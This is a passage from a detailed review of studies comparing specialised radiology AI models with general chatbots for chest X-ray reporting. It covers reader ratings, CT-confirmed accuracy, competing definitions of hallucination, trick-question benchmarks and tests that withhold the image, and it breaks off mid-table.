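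An older study, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025), asked readers for a full ranking of reports from a specialised model, radiologists and GPT-4V. According to EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*, readers ranked GPT-4V's report lowest 73.6% of the time and most often put the radiologist's second. Like GPT-4V, Gemini 2.5 and Harrison.Rad 1 now have successors, so both studies describe past generations of models.

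Radiologists may also object to how chatbots write. A study in *npj Digital Medicine* gave both kinds of model only text, so differences in their writing couldn't come from differences in image reading. The models wrote impressions for 200 CT reports on cancer patients, and ten clinicians rated them blind alongside radiologists' own impressions. TechTarget reports that the model customised for radiology was similar to the radiologists in completeness, correctness and conciseness. The general model was significantly less concise, even when the researchers told it to be as brief as possible. Fine-tuning on a hospital's own reports teaches a model how much its radiologists normally write, and a one-line instruction apparently doesn't work as well.

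Seah argues that specialised models will keep their advantage in radiology. In his view, a chatbot may reason well about a finding but can't report one it fails to detect, and the hospital images and reports needed to train it to detect findings are not on the public web. Hong's results support this argument for Harrison.Rad 1, but not as a general rule. MAIRA-2 was also trained on hospital films, yet readers found that it hallucinated nearly twice as often as Gemini.

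### Five specialised models in an emergency department

The study by Lim and colleagues shows how much specialised models differ from one another. It included 478 emergency patients who came to a hospital in Seoul with fever or respiratory symptoms and had CT the same day. Five specialised models each wrote a report on every patient from the frontal film alone. Three thoracic radiologists then rated these reports and the one from the hospital's files alongside the film, in random order and without knowing the source of each. Each source therefore received 1,434 ratings, three per patient.

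The main measure was RADPEER, a scale that the American College of Radiology designed for radiologists to review one another's work. A score of 1 means that the reviewer agrees with the report. A 2 marks an understandable miss, and a 3 marks one that a competent reader should not have made. The reviewer adds "b" if the discrepancy is clinically significant, so 3b is the worst score. The raters also used a separate scale to record how much editing each report needed before a doctor could use it.

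| Source | Rated 3b | Acceptable as is or with minor edits | Acceptable as is | Hallucination | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
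| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

AIRead had fewer serious misses than the radiologists or any other model, and Lingshu had eight times as many as AIRead. AIRead's much larger training set probably explains part of the difference. MAIRA-2 was also built to write reports but did worse than MedGemma, a broad medical model, so being built for that task was not enough on its own.

The values in the last column have little relation to those in the first. Raters scored Lingshu's language as good or excellent 88.0% of the time, ten percentage points more often than the radiologists' reports. Yet Lingshu missed all nine pneumothoraces in the study, including a large one on the right in a 26-year-old man with chest pain.

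MedGemma had the opposite problem of listing too many possibilities. On the same man's film, it described the lung tissue squashed by the escaped air as a possible mass, infection, fluid or consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). Lim and colleagues think these lists helped MedGemma on RADPEER but made its reports harder to use. Some of its reports also contained incomplete sentences. The clarity scores are not very reliable, however, because the three raters agreed poorly on them and one consistently marked MedGemma down for its lists.

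MedVersa's report on this film included an invented statement about communication with a physician. Such a statement is easy to overlook, but it could lead a nurse or junior doctor to assume that someone has already alerted a physician.

### What the hallucination rates leave out

Lim and colleagues defined hallucination as information that nobody could derive from a single frontal film, such as a patient's history, a side view, an earlier examination or a measurement. Hong's definition is similar, and MAIRA-2's hallucination rates in the two studies were close, at 17.4% and 19.3%. MAIRA-2 was at a disadvantage in the Seoul study because it received none of the side views, earlier films or clinical details it can use.

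The definition of hallucination excludes false findings. When MedVersa reported a pneumothorax that a 35-year-old patient did not have, Lim and colleagues counted the error as a false positive, not a hallucination. AIRead's hallucination rate of 0.3% therefore means that it almost never invented a context for the film. The rate does not measure how often AIRead reported a disease that was absent, which the CT results below show happened fairly often.

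The study's design also explains much of the radiologists' near-perfect rate. Lim and colleagues excluded 19 patients whose original reports compared the film with an earlier one, and left three more out of the hallucination analysis because their reports contained measurements. In the remaining reports, the radiologists had little opportunity to write anything that would count as a hallucination. The only one recorded against them was a disputed finding that a rater had put in the wrong category.

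### Did AIRead beat the radiologists?

AIRead outperforms the other models by a large margin, but its lead over the radiologists is less secure, partly because of who ran the study. In the preprint by Lim and colleagues, co-senior authors Saehoon Kim and Hyungjin Kim list affiliations with Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. The three raters were also authors, though they list only hospital and university affiliations.

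Blinding can't fully remove the effect of style. MedGemma's very long reports were easy to tell from the radiologists' short ones. AIRead's reports had a median length of ten words, the closest of any model to the radiologists' five. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that raters used to concise reports may have favoured similar ones. Such a preference matters most for ratings of clarity and of the amount of editing needed, and less for errors such as a missed pneumothorax.

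Lim and colleagues also warn that the radiologists may have performed below their usual standard. From early 2024, a nationwide strike by medical students, residents and fellows left board-certified radiologists to cover the emergency department on top of their normal work. But this can explain only part of the gap. Before then, trainees had read most of the films, and the study reports the two groups separately:

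| Who wrote the original report | Patients | Radiologists' reports rated 3b | AIRead's reports rated 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 358 | 13.3% | 5.6% |
| Board-certified radiologists | 120 | 15.8% | 4.4% |

AIRead led by nearly eight points on the trainees' films, where the strike should have had little effect. The "radiologists" in the headline comparison were mostly trainees, which is a realistic standard for a busy emergency department but a lower one than the word "radiologists" suggests. However, some of the original reports may have been finished after the CT scan was available, which would have made the radiologists look more accurate.

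Human reports scored much better in a test of another Soombit.ai model, KARA-CXR, which Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues published in *Radiology* in September 2025. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes how seven thoracic radiologists assessed the model's reports in three clinical settings without a reference report. They accepted 88.4% of KARA-CXR's reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' by the standard criterion. KARA-CXR's reports were less likely to pass without any revision, according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), and most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not consider them reliable enough to replace a radiologist's.

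KARA-CXR's 88.4% is close to AIRead's 84.5%. The human figures are much further apart, at 89.2% in Hwang's study and 74.3% in Lim's. The patients and raters differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but AIRead seems to have beaten the human reports as much because those reports were weak as because the model was unusually strong.

In the Healthcare AI Challenge, which Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology ran at the college's 2025 annual meeting, radiologists rated 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of reports written by radiologists. The 113 raters made 2,840 blinded evaluations, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results*, so no single department's preferences could dominate the result. Across the three studies, the best report-writing models range from 14 points behind radiologists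 to ten points ahead on acceptability, and none of the studies produced a comparable result for a commercial chatbot.

### What same-day CT confirmed

Raters who see only the X-ray can miss whatever the report's writer missed, so Lim and colleagues also checked the reports against the patients' CT scans. Thoracic radiologists reviewed the scans for 15 abnormalities after the reader study ended, and a program extracted the findings each report asserted. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, for four common abnormalities.

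| Source | Lung opacity | Pleural effusion | Enlarged heart | Nodule or mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 60.7% / 85.1% | 43.1% / 97.5% | 21.3% / 98.3% | 20.5% / 97.0% |
| AIRead | 77.8% / 70.6% | 68.3% / 92.0% | 86.7% / 77.9% | 36.6% / 87.4% |
| MedGemma | 76.7% / 47.5% | 71.8% / 75.0% | 73.3% / 81.1% | 26.8% / 82.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | 51.4% / 82.8% | 43.6% / 91.3% | 72.0% / 85.6% | 7.1% / 98.1% |
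| MedVersa | 39.3% / 86.9% | 48.0% / 97.1% | 69.3% / 87.3% | 3.6% / 98.4% |
| Lingshu | 16.3% / 89.1% | 21.3% / 90.2% | 86.7% / 61.5% | 0.9% / 99.5% |

AIRead found more abnormalities than the radiologists in every column but also raised more false alarms, so part of its advantage comes from a greater tendency to report findings. Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 100, helps to separate this tendency from skill. It is zero for reports written at random and 100 for perfect ones. For lung opacity, meaning a patch of lung that looks abnormally white, the index is almost the same for the radiologists (45.8) and AIRead (48.4). For pleural effusion, it is 40.6 for the radiologists and 60.3 for AIRead, so AIRead was better at distinguishing patients with an effusion from those without one.

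The radiologists' very low sensitivity for an enlarged heart is harder to interpret. About half of the films were taken with the X-ray beam entering from the front, which makes the heart look bigger than it is, and radiologists learn to allow for this. A doctor writing five words about a feverish patient may also choose not to mention a slightly large heart, and the comparison counts both decisions as misses.

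MedGemma's results show that RADPEER scores can fail to reflect false positives. Its reports mentioned an opacity in 116 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none, yet its rate of clinically significant discrepancies, including understandable ones, did not differ significantly from the radiologists' rate. Reports that list many possibilities rarely leave out the right one, and raters seem to have penalised the extra ones only lightly. The count of 116 may be too high if the extraction program treated phrases such as "possible consolidation" as firm findings.

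False alarms become a bigger problem where disease is less common. Suppose that AIRead reads the films of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a lung opacity, and that its sensitivity and specificity are the same as in Seoul:

- of the 100 patients with an opacity, it reports about 78 and misses 22
- of the 900 without one, it reports an opacity in about 265

AIRead would therefore report an opacity in 343 patients, but fewer than a quarter of them (78) would have one. In the Seoul study, 54% of patients had an opacity, so three-quarters of AIRead's positive reports were right. A positive report is much less likely to be right in a clinic where most patients are well.

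At the radiologists' rates, the same 1,000 patients would produce about 61 correct reports of an opacity, 39 misses and 134 false alarms. AIRead would find 17 more opacities but raise about 131 more false alarms, nearly eight for each extra patient found. That could be worthwhile in an emergency department where a CT scanner is nearby and untreated pneumonia can kill, but in a screening programme it would mean a great many unnecessary scans. MedGemma would find about as many opacities as AIRead, but with about 472 false alarms. In practice the rates would also shift, because people with mild symptoms tend to have fainter abnormalities, which are easier to miss.

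Ten patients had miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through the lungs, and one had free air in the abdomen, often a sign of a perforated bowel. No report from any source mentioned either of these serious conditions. As with fluid around the heart, this is partly a limit of the plain film.

### Lung nodules

Larger nodules are more worrying because they are common, may be early cancers and are sometimes visible on a plain X-ray. In a study published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2026, researchers at the University of Zurich tested six vision-language models on 247 chest X-rays with CT-based reference labels. The most sensitive model detected 27.3% of the nodules, according to *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules*, a summary from the university's Department of Quantitative Biomedicine. Specificity ranged from moderate to excellent. The researchers did not fine-tune the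 models or try to improve the prompts, so such models could probably do better than 27.3%.

The Zurich models' performance also isn't obviously worse than human performance. In Seoul, where the CT reviewers counted every non-calcified nodule of 4 mm or more, the radiologists' reports mentioned a nodule or mass in only 23 of the 112 patients who had one. AIRead's reports did so in 41 of the 112. Many of the unreported nodules would have been too small or too well hidden behind the ribs and heart for anyone to see on the X-ray. The two studies used different films, so their percentages can't be used to rank the Zurich models against the Seoul radiologists.

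A report that mentions no nodule gives a patient only limited reassurance. In the Seoul group, 23% of all patients had a nodule on CT, compared with 18% (71 of 391) of those whose AIRead report mentioned none and 20% (89 of 444) of those whose radiologist's report mentioned none.

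## Tests built to count hallucinated findings

Readers in the study by Hong and colleagues found hallucinations in 10.8% of Gemini 2.5's chest X-ray reports. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) found them in 95.7% of Gemini 3 Flash's chest X-ray descriptions. The studies used different X-rays and different versions of Gemini, but most of the gap probably comes from what each group counted as a hallucination.

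### What counts as a hallucination

Hong's team and Lim and colleagues counted only information that the model could not have got from its input, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. Wang and Li count both unsupported findings and omitted ones, so a missed fracture is a hallucination too. Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, counted fabricated findings and mistakes about the body part or type of scan, but not omissions. Other researchers use trick questions. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, mark a model down when it fails to detect that a question doesn't fit the image or contains a false claim.

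One report can pass one of these tests and fail another. Take the invented film of the 68-year-old again, with a nodule in the left lung and a small effusion on the right, and suppose that two models describe it:

> Draft A: Small right pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax.
>
> Draft B: Nodule in the left upper lung. Small right pleural effusion, unchanged from the previous examination.

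| Definition | Draft A (omits the nodule) | Draft B (invents a comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues: information the film cannot provide | Passes | Fails |
| Wang and Li: a fabricated or omitted finding | Fails | Passes |
| von der Stück and colleagues: a fabricated finding or misidentified image | Passes | Probably passes |

Draft A is more dangerous because the nodule might be cancer, but only Wang and Li's definition covers its error. Neither draft shows how the models would handle a trick question. If asked how large the left pneumothorax is, the model behind Draft B might answer "moderate", even though it reported no pneumothorax when it described the film unprompted.

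### HalluCXR

Wang and Li took 856 frontal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, 153 of them normal. They gave each X-ray to six models with three prompts, which produced 15,408 outputs. One prompt asked for a description of all visible findings, another asked a yes/no question about a single finding, and the third asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the image.

Two of the models were commercial chatbots, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and three were smaller general models that anyone can download. The only medical model was BiomedCLIP, which measures how closely an image matches each entry in a fixed list of findings and reports the entries that pass a threshold. It doesn't write text, so it can't invent a patient's history or pad out an answer, and its results are therefore weak evidence about specialised models that write reports.

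A keyword program searched each output for 12 findings, allowing for negations such as "no evidence of". It compared the results with labels that another program had extracted from the radiologist's report. The table gives the percentage of outputs with at least one fabrication or omission.

| Model | Description | Differential diagnosis | Yes/no question | All prompts | Normal films, all prompts |
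|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 96.5% | 29.8% | 71.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 97.2% | 20.8% | 71.2% | 89.1% |
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1% | 79.1% | 27.6% | 61.9% | 7.6% |

These rates are very high, but the standard is strict. A description fails if it gets even one of the 12 findings wrong, and 250 of the films had four or more findings to get right. Wang and Li didn't score a second radiologist's reports this way, so it is unclear how often a competent person would fail. The differential diagnosis prompt is harsher still because it invites the model to name conditions that the film may not show, so a sensible answer that mentions possible pneumonia can count as a fabrication.

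The two chatbots have almost the same overall error rate, but on normal films Gemini 3 Flash's outputs contained an error 89.1% of the time, compared with 54.0% for GPT-5.1. BiomedCLIP did far better on normal films but had errors in 81.1% of its outputs for films with exactly one finding. Most of its errors were omissions, so its good result on normal films partly reflects a tendency to report little.

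Wang and Li conclude that hallucinations are most severe on normal films. Across the models, 51.9% of the errors on normal films received the worst severity grade, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal films. However, only one of the six models, Gemini 3 Flash, made severe errors in a larger share of its outputs on normal films than on every group of abnormal films. The grading may also contribute to the higher percentage on normal films. These films have no abnormalities to miss, so almost every error is a fabrication, and Wang and Li give an invented pneumothorax on a normal film as an example of the worst grade.

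The models also reported common findings too often and rare ones not often enough. They most often fabricated lung opacity, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, and they missed 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces. Only 18 films had a fracture and 21 a pneumothorax, so these percentages are imprecise, but the pattern matches the effect of training data frequency described earlier. Missing a pneumothorax is dangerous because a large one may need treatment within minutes.

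### How far to trust the counts

HalluCXR takes its reference labels from radiologists' reports, so it penalises a model for reporting a real finding that the radiologist left out, as the automatic scores do. Wang and Li reduce this problem slightly by not penalising mentions of findings that the labels mark as uncertain.

Wang and Li used Gemini to judge the severity and finer types of errors in the outputs of five models. It sorted the errors into eight types: fabrication, omission, wrong location, wrong severity, faulty reasoning, generic template text, self-contradiction and invented detail. GPT-5.1 was a second judge for some of these outputs, so Wang and Li excluded its own outputs from the AI grading. But Gemini did grade the outputs of Gemini 3 Flash.

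Gemini, the main judge, doesn't seem to distinguish well between outputs with and without hallucinations. Two of the study's authors, who have clinical informatics training but are not described as radiologists, checked a sample of outputs by hand. Of the 210 outputs that both they and Gemini assessed, they considered 38 free of hallucination, but Gemini flagged 34 of those as containing hallucinations. Gemini's F1 score was 0.907, while flagging every output would have scored 0.90.

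BiomedCLIP's results raise the same doubt. On normal films, the keyword program found an error of any kind in 7.6% of BiomedCLIP's outputs, while the AI judge found a severe error in 32.8%. BiomedCLIP only lists findings, so the two methods should nearly agree. Either the judge flags errors too readily, or it is using details in the radiologists' reports that the labels leave out. The keyword counts are more trustworthy, with an F1 of 0.959 against the human annotations, though the same two people made those annotations.

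In a study at University Hospital Aachen, von der Stück and colleagues showed seven models 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images that clearly showed the patient's disease, and asked for the most likely diagnosis. They did this both with and without giving the patient's age, sex and symptoms. Two board-certified radiologists checked the answers and found fabricated findings in 74.4% of them. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 51.7%, and Perplexity AI the highest, at 82.8%.

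The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and requiring a diagnosis from a single image encourages guessing. Still, the radiologists' results suggest that the high rates in HalluCXR aren't simply due to poor labels. Providing clinical details lowered the share of answers with a fabrication from 81.4% to 67.4%, but not necessarily because the models made better use of the image. Von der Stück and colleagues found that the models often justified their diagnoses by citing the symptoms, without referring to specific features of the image.

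### Long answers and yes/no questions

Hallucinated outputs in HalluCXR averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for clean ones. Wang and Li therefore propose output length as a warning sign that needs no reference report. At their best threshold, 745 characters, a length check would flag 68.7% of the outputs with errors and 10.7% of the clean ones.

Longer reports are more likely to contain an error partly because they make more statements. If each statement had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a report with five statements would have a 23% chance of containing at least one error and a report with 40 would have an 87% chance, even though their statements were equally accurate on average.

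The mix of prompts also inflates the result. Yes/no questions produce short answers with few errors, while the other prompts produce long answers with many, so length partly reflects which prompt was used. When one flawed output and one clean one were compared from the whole set, the flawed one was longer 78% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Among descriptions alone, this fell to 64.5%, so length would be a fairly weak warning of errors for a hospital that always used the same prompt. Length also doesn't explain the difference between the chatbots, since GPT-5.1's descriptions were on average about 70% longer than Gemini 3 Flash's but contained errors less often.

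Switching from open description to yes/no questions cut the hallucination rate by an average of 55 percentage points across the models that write text, and Wang and Li recommend it as the easiest safeguard. Much of the drop is expected, because each answer covers one finding instead of 12. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate of the six models, 20.8%, but it could have achieved this by answering yes to almost every question. Yes was the correct answer to 79% of the questions, so a model that always said yes would be wrong 21% of the time.

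A model that always answers yes scores 50% on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Gemini 3 Flash scored 52.7%, while GPT-5.1 scored 74.2% and BiomedCLIP 74.1%. Gemini's tendency to answer yes also explains part of its poor result on normal films, where every yes is wrong. Even if all its descriptions and differential diagnoses of normal films contained errors, at least two-thirds of its yes/no answers must also have been flagged to produce the overall rate of 89.1%.

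A more basic limitation of yes/no questions is that someone has to know what to ask. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may never ask about a nodule.

Wang and Li also tried combining the six models by vote. When they accepted any finding that at least one model mentioned, the fabrication rate was 32.9% and 12.4% of the real findings were missed. Requiring three models to agree cut fabrications to 5.4% but raised omissions to 53.0%. Weighting each model's vote by how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy gave a better compromise, with 9.9% fabrications, but still missed 35.8% of the real findings. Voting might therefore help to screen out false alarms, but it can't replace a human reader.

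### Trick questions

Cao and Peng's benchmark, Multi-Med, contains 1,000 questions about chest X-rays, CT and MRI scans, pathology slides and electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). A quarter are ordinary questions. The rest fall into three equal groups:

- mismatch questions, which come with an unrelated type of image
- false-premise questions, which take for granted something the image doesn't show, such as "How severe is the effusion?" for a patient without one
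- false-suggestion questions, which state an incorrect clinical claim outright

Cao and Peng tested ten models and compared general models with medical ones of the same size, measured in billions of parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Ordinary | Mismatch | False premise | False suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (general) | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
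| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general) | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 62.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 38.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o (general) | 64.0 | 99.2 | 83.2 | 34.4 | 70.2 |

In both same-size pairs, the general model scored higher on every type of question and every type of image. But GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the only commercial chatbot tested, and none of the medical models was built mainly to write reports. The overall scores also exaggerate some gaps, because three-quarters of the questions are traps. When Cao and Peng ranked the models on each combination of question and image type, MedGemma-27B's average rank did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4o and the two Qwen3-VL models.

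False suggestions were the hardest trap for every model except LLaVA-Med. Even Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored best on them, resisted only 38.0%. They are probably also the most clinically relevant trap, because doctors often write a suspected diagnosis on the request form and some of these suspicions are wrong, whereas a radiology department seldom sends a model a picture of the wrong organ.

An older benchmark, *MedVH* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that a model can be good at spotting mismatched images and still write inaccurate reports. It tested several models, including GPT-4V and CheXagent, which is fine-tuned on chest X-rays. When the researchers swapped the chest film for an unrelated image, such as a retina or an X-ray of a different organ, GPT-4V recognised the mismatch in 97.8% of cases and CheXagent in only 15.4%. But CheXagent did better when the models had to write reports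 on 200 chest films. According to the reference labels, 46.1% of the diseases it mentioned were not present, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4V.

The reversal makes sense because telling a retina from a chest requires almost no medical knowledge, while describing a chest film requires a great deal. CheXagent may also have had an advantage on the reports, because the films came from MIMIC-CXR, which developers of chest X-ray models commonly use for training.

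A high rejection rate for false claims can also be misleading if the model rejects most true claims too. CheXagent rejected 96.4% of the wrong answers that Gu and colleagues suggested, but also 76.8% of the correct ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, the alternative it offered was seldom right. Without any suggestion, it answered 46.2% of the same questions correctly, the best result of any model on that task.

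### Why medical training might increase hallucination

Cao and Peng take their results as a sign that medical fine-tuning can produce "an illusion of progress", adding knowledge while making a model easier to mislead. Their comparison can't establish this, because the models in each pair differ in more than medical training. They compared MedGemma-4B with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL rather than with its parent model, Gemma 3, which is the obvious control.

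Other results in their study suggest that a model's size and generation matter a great deal. The two MedGemma models both scored 51.2% on ordinary questions, but on false premises the larger one scored 70.0% and the smaller one 2.4%. Qwen2-VL-7B, an older general model, scored 20.0% on false premises, far below the newer and smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, a text-only study, similarly cautions that the general and medical models it compared also differed in generation and scale, so the general models' success didn't show that medical fine-tuning was ineffective.

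Gu and colleagues favour the explanation that fine-tuning on medical data erodes the general reasoning a model needs to recognise a nonsensical question. LLaVA-Med seems to fit, since it did worse than LLaVA-1.5 even on ordinary questions. But its score of 0 out of 250 on false premises is too low for poor reasoning alone to explain, because Cao and Peng's questions have answer choices and random guessing would normally get some right. LLaVA-Med must have accepted the false premise every time or failed to answer in a form that the scoring accepted. In the Aachen study, where the models answered freely, LLaVA-Med did not trail the general model LLaVA-1.6. It gave the correct diagnosis in 10.6% of readings and LLaVA-1.6 in 8.1%, both poor results.

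The MedGemma results are stronger evidence that fine-tuning doesn't cause a general loss of ability. Sellergren and colleagues found that MedGemma scored only slightly lower than Gemma 3 models of the same size on standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning. But these tests rarely reward a model for objecting to the question, so fine-tuning could still weaken that skill.

Medical training may make models less likely to object to a faulty question, because sets of medical training questions usually pair each question with an image that can answer it. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023), in *Med-HALT*, found a related effect in text-only models, which became worse at avoiding hallucination after being trained to follow instructions, especially in the Llama family. Gu and colleagues also found that most models improved when the prompt hinted that the suggested answer might be wrong.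 A hint can't supply missing medical knowledge, so at least some of the failures must come from how readily the models accept what they are told.

Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, propose another explanation. They argue that a model trained on a limited set of clinical material learns strong expectations about what images will show, and that these override an ambiguous image. They present no experiment to test this. Five of the six models in HalluCXR were general ones, and the group still over-reported common findings, so such expectations don't require medical fine-tuning.

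Strong expectations could also lead a specialised model to omit findings. If most of its training reports describe normal lungs, "normal" becomes the safe guess. Lingshu behaved like this in the Seoul emergency study, where it reported almost none of the nodules that CT confirmed. Those omissions count as hallucinations under Wang and Li's definition but not under Lim's.

The best-supported explanation covers only one kind of error, phrases copied from training reports. Lim and colleagues describe a 29-year-old man with chest discomfort, whose film showed air in the centre of the chest and under the skin. MAIRA-2's report compared the film with an earlier one that the model had never received, and Lingshu's report did the same for a 35-year-old man. The experiment described earlier provides direct evidence of the cause, because removing such phrases from the training reports and retraining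 the model nearly eliminated them from its output. AIRead also learned from millions of reports but almost never invented this kind of context, so the fault is avoidable.

Copied phrases can't explain why a model fails a multiple-choice question about the wrong organ. There is therefore good evidence that training on unedited reports makes a model invent comparisons, but much weaker evidence that medical fine-tuning in general makes models easier to mislead. A proper test of the second claim would give a model the same trick questions before and after its medical training.

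### Two text-only results

People who argue that general models are better most often cite hallucination-free rates of 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for medical ones. The figures come from *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), which tested seven general and four medical models on Med-HALT, the benchmark by Pal and colleagues. Alshahrani and Behzad use these rates in their review of medical imaging to argue that buyers shouldn't assume a specialised model is safer.

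Med-HALT contains no images. Three of its seven tasks use multiple-choice questions from medical examinations in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. They test whether a model can judge if a randomly suggested answer is correct, recognise when none of the options is right, and identify nonsense questions. The other four tasks test recall of the medical literature, such as giving an article's title from its PubMed number. A model can do poorly at this recall and still describe a chest film well, or the reverse.

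Alshahrani and Behzad concede that Med-HALT is "weighted toward language-mediated reasoning tasks", but this understates the problem for a review of imaging. Their abstract also misreports another result from the same source. Asking models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons tested. The abstract instead reports a reduction of up to 86.4%, which is a different and much stronger claim.

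The 25-point gap may still be informative about medical text, but with only four medical models, it depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Scores for MedGemma alone ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

A more recent comparison appeared in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, 2026. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) describes how Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against two clinical AI tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on 500 questions from two public benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench, where a panel of three AI models assessed the answers. They also did better on 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. For each of these, three physicians from a group of 12 ranked the answers without knowing which system had written them.

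Seah says that all of these tasks were text-based, and Spichak doesn't mention any images either. Seah works for Harrison.ai, which has an interest in showing that the result doesn't extend to radiology, but he appears to be right on this point. OpenEvidence and UpToDate are tools for looking up medical evidence, so the fact that a chatbot beat them on written questions doesn't show whether a chatbot reads X-rays better than MAIRA-2 or Harrison.Rad.

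The study is contested even as a comparison of text models. OpenEvidence called for its retraction and made three main objections. It argued that the general models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers in training, a concern the journal's peer reviewers had also raised. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, the company also complained that HealthBench, which OpenAI created, rewards arbitrary choices of style. Finally, it alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and published the study after it refused. Oermann responded that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the institution's and journal's rules required.

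The objection about training data is reasonable for MedQA and HealthBench, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the 100 physician questions, which the researchers added in response to the reviewers. Those questions have other weaknesses. UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for the answers, and the researchers published only some of the questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who considered the physician questions the most compelling part of the study, told Spichak that the physicians' ranking would favour general models because they write more fluently.

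A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed general models, but the company helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

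## Tests that remove the image

The imaging studies so far all gave the model some kind of image. A simpler test asks about an image without supplying one. The model should point out that the image is missing, since any description can come only from the wording of the question and the model's training. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues ran the best-known version at Stanford and reported it in *Mirage* (2026). They call a confident description of an absent image a mirage, to distinguish it from the errors a model makes about an image it has.

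### Phantom-0

The Phantom-0 test set has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays and retinal photographs to birds and licence plates. The model receives only the text of each question, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5 then checks whether the answer mentions a missing image or expresses any uncertainty. An answer that does neither counts as a mirage.

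Every frontier model in the test, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described absent images more than 60% of the time on average. When Asadi and colleagues added a common type of evaluation instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", most models' rates rose to 90–100%. The scoring may slightly overstate these rates, because a model that declined for another reason, such as a policy against medical advice, could also count as producing a mirage.

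The invented details are specific and often contradictory. When asked what tissue a missing slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each cited microscopic features that fit its answer. GPT-5 also wrote a full report on a non-existent chest X-ray and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality. A false normal result is arguably worse than an invented disease because it gives nobody a reason to check the image again.

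Asadi and colleagues studied which diseases a model tends to invent by asking Gemini 3 Pro for a description and final diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image: chest X-ray, brain MRI, electrocardiogram, pathology slide and skin mole. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most frequent results, but diseases were more common overall. Many of these diseases, such as melanoma, carcinoma and STEMI (a type of heart attack), needed urgent attention.

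The prompt for these runs falsely stated "number of image attachments: 1", so the experiment shows what the model writes when software reports an image that isn't there. Asking for a "final diagnosis" also encourages the model to name a disease. Models usually acknowledged missing images more often in the companies' own apps than through the programming interface that outside software uses, but mentioning an attachment largely removed this advantage.

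### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues use the mirage score to measure how much of its accuracy on a question set a model keeps without the images:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

For example, MicroVQA has 1,042 questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them correctly without the images, or 43.8%, and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5, or 71%. Across four chatbots and six question sets, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when they had no images. The published counts for three of the chatbots allow the same calculation on two of the medical sets:

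| Question set | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
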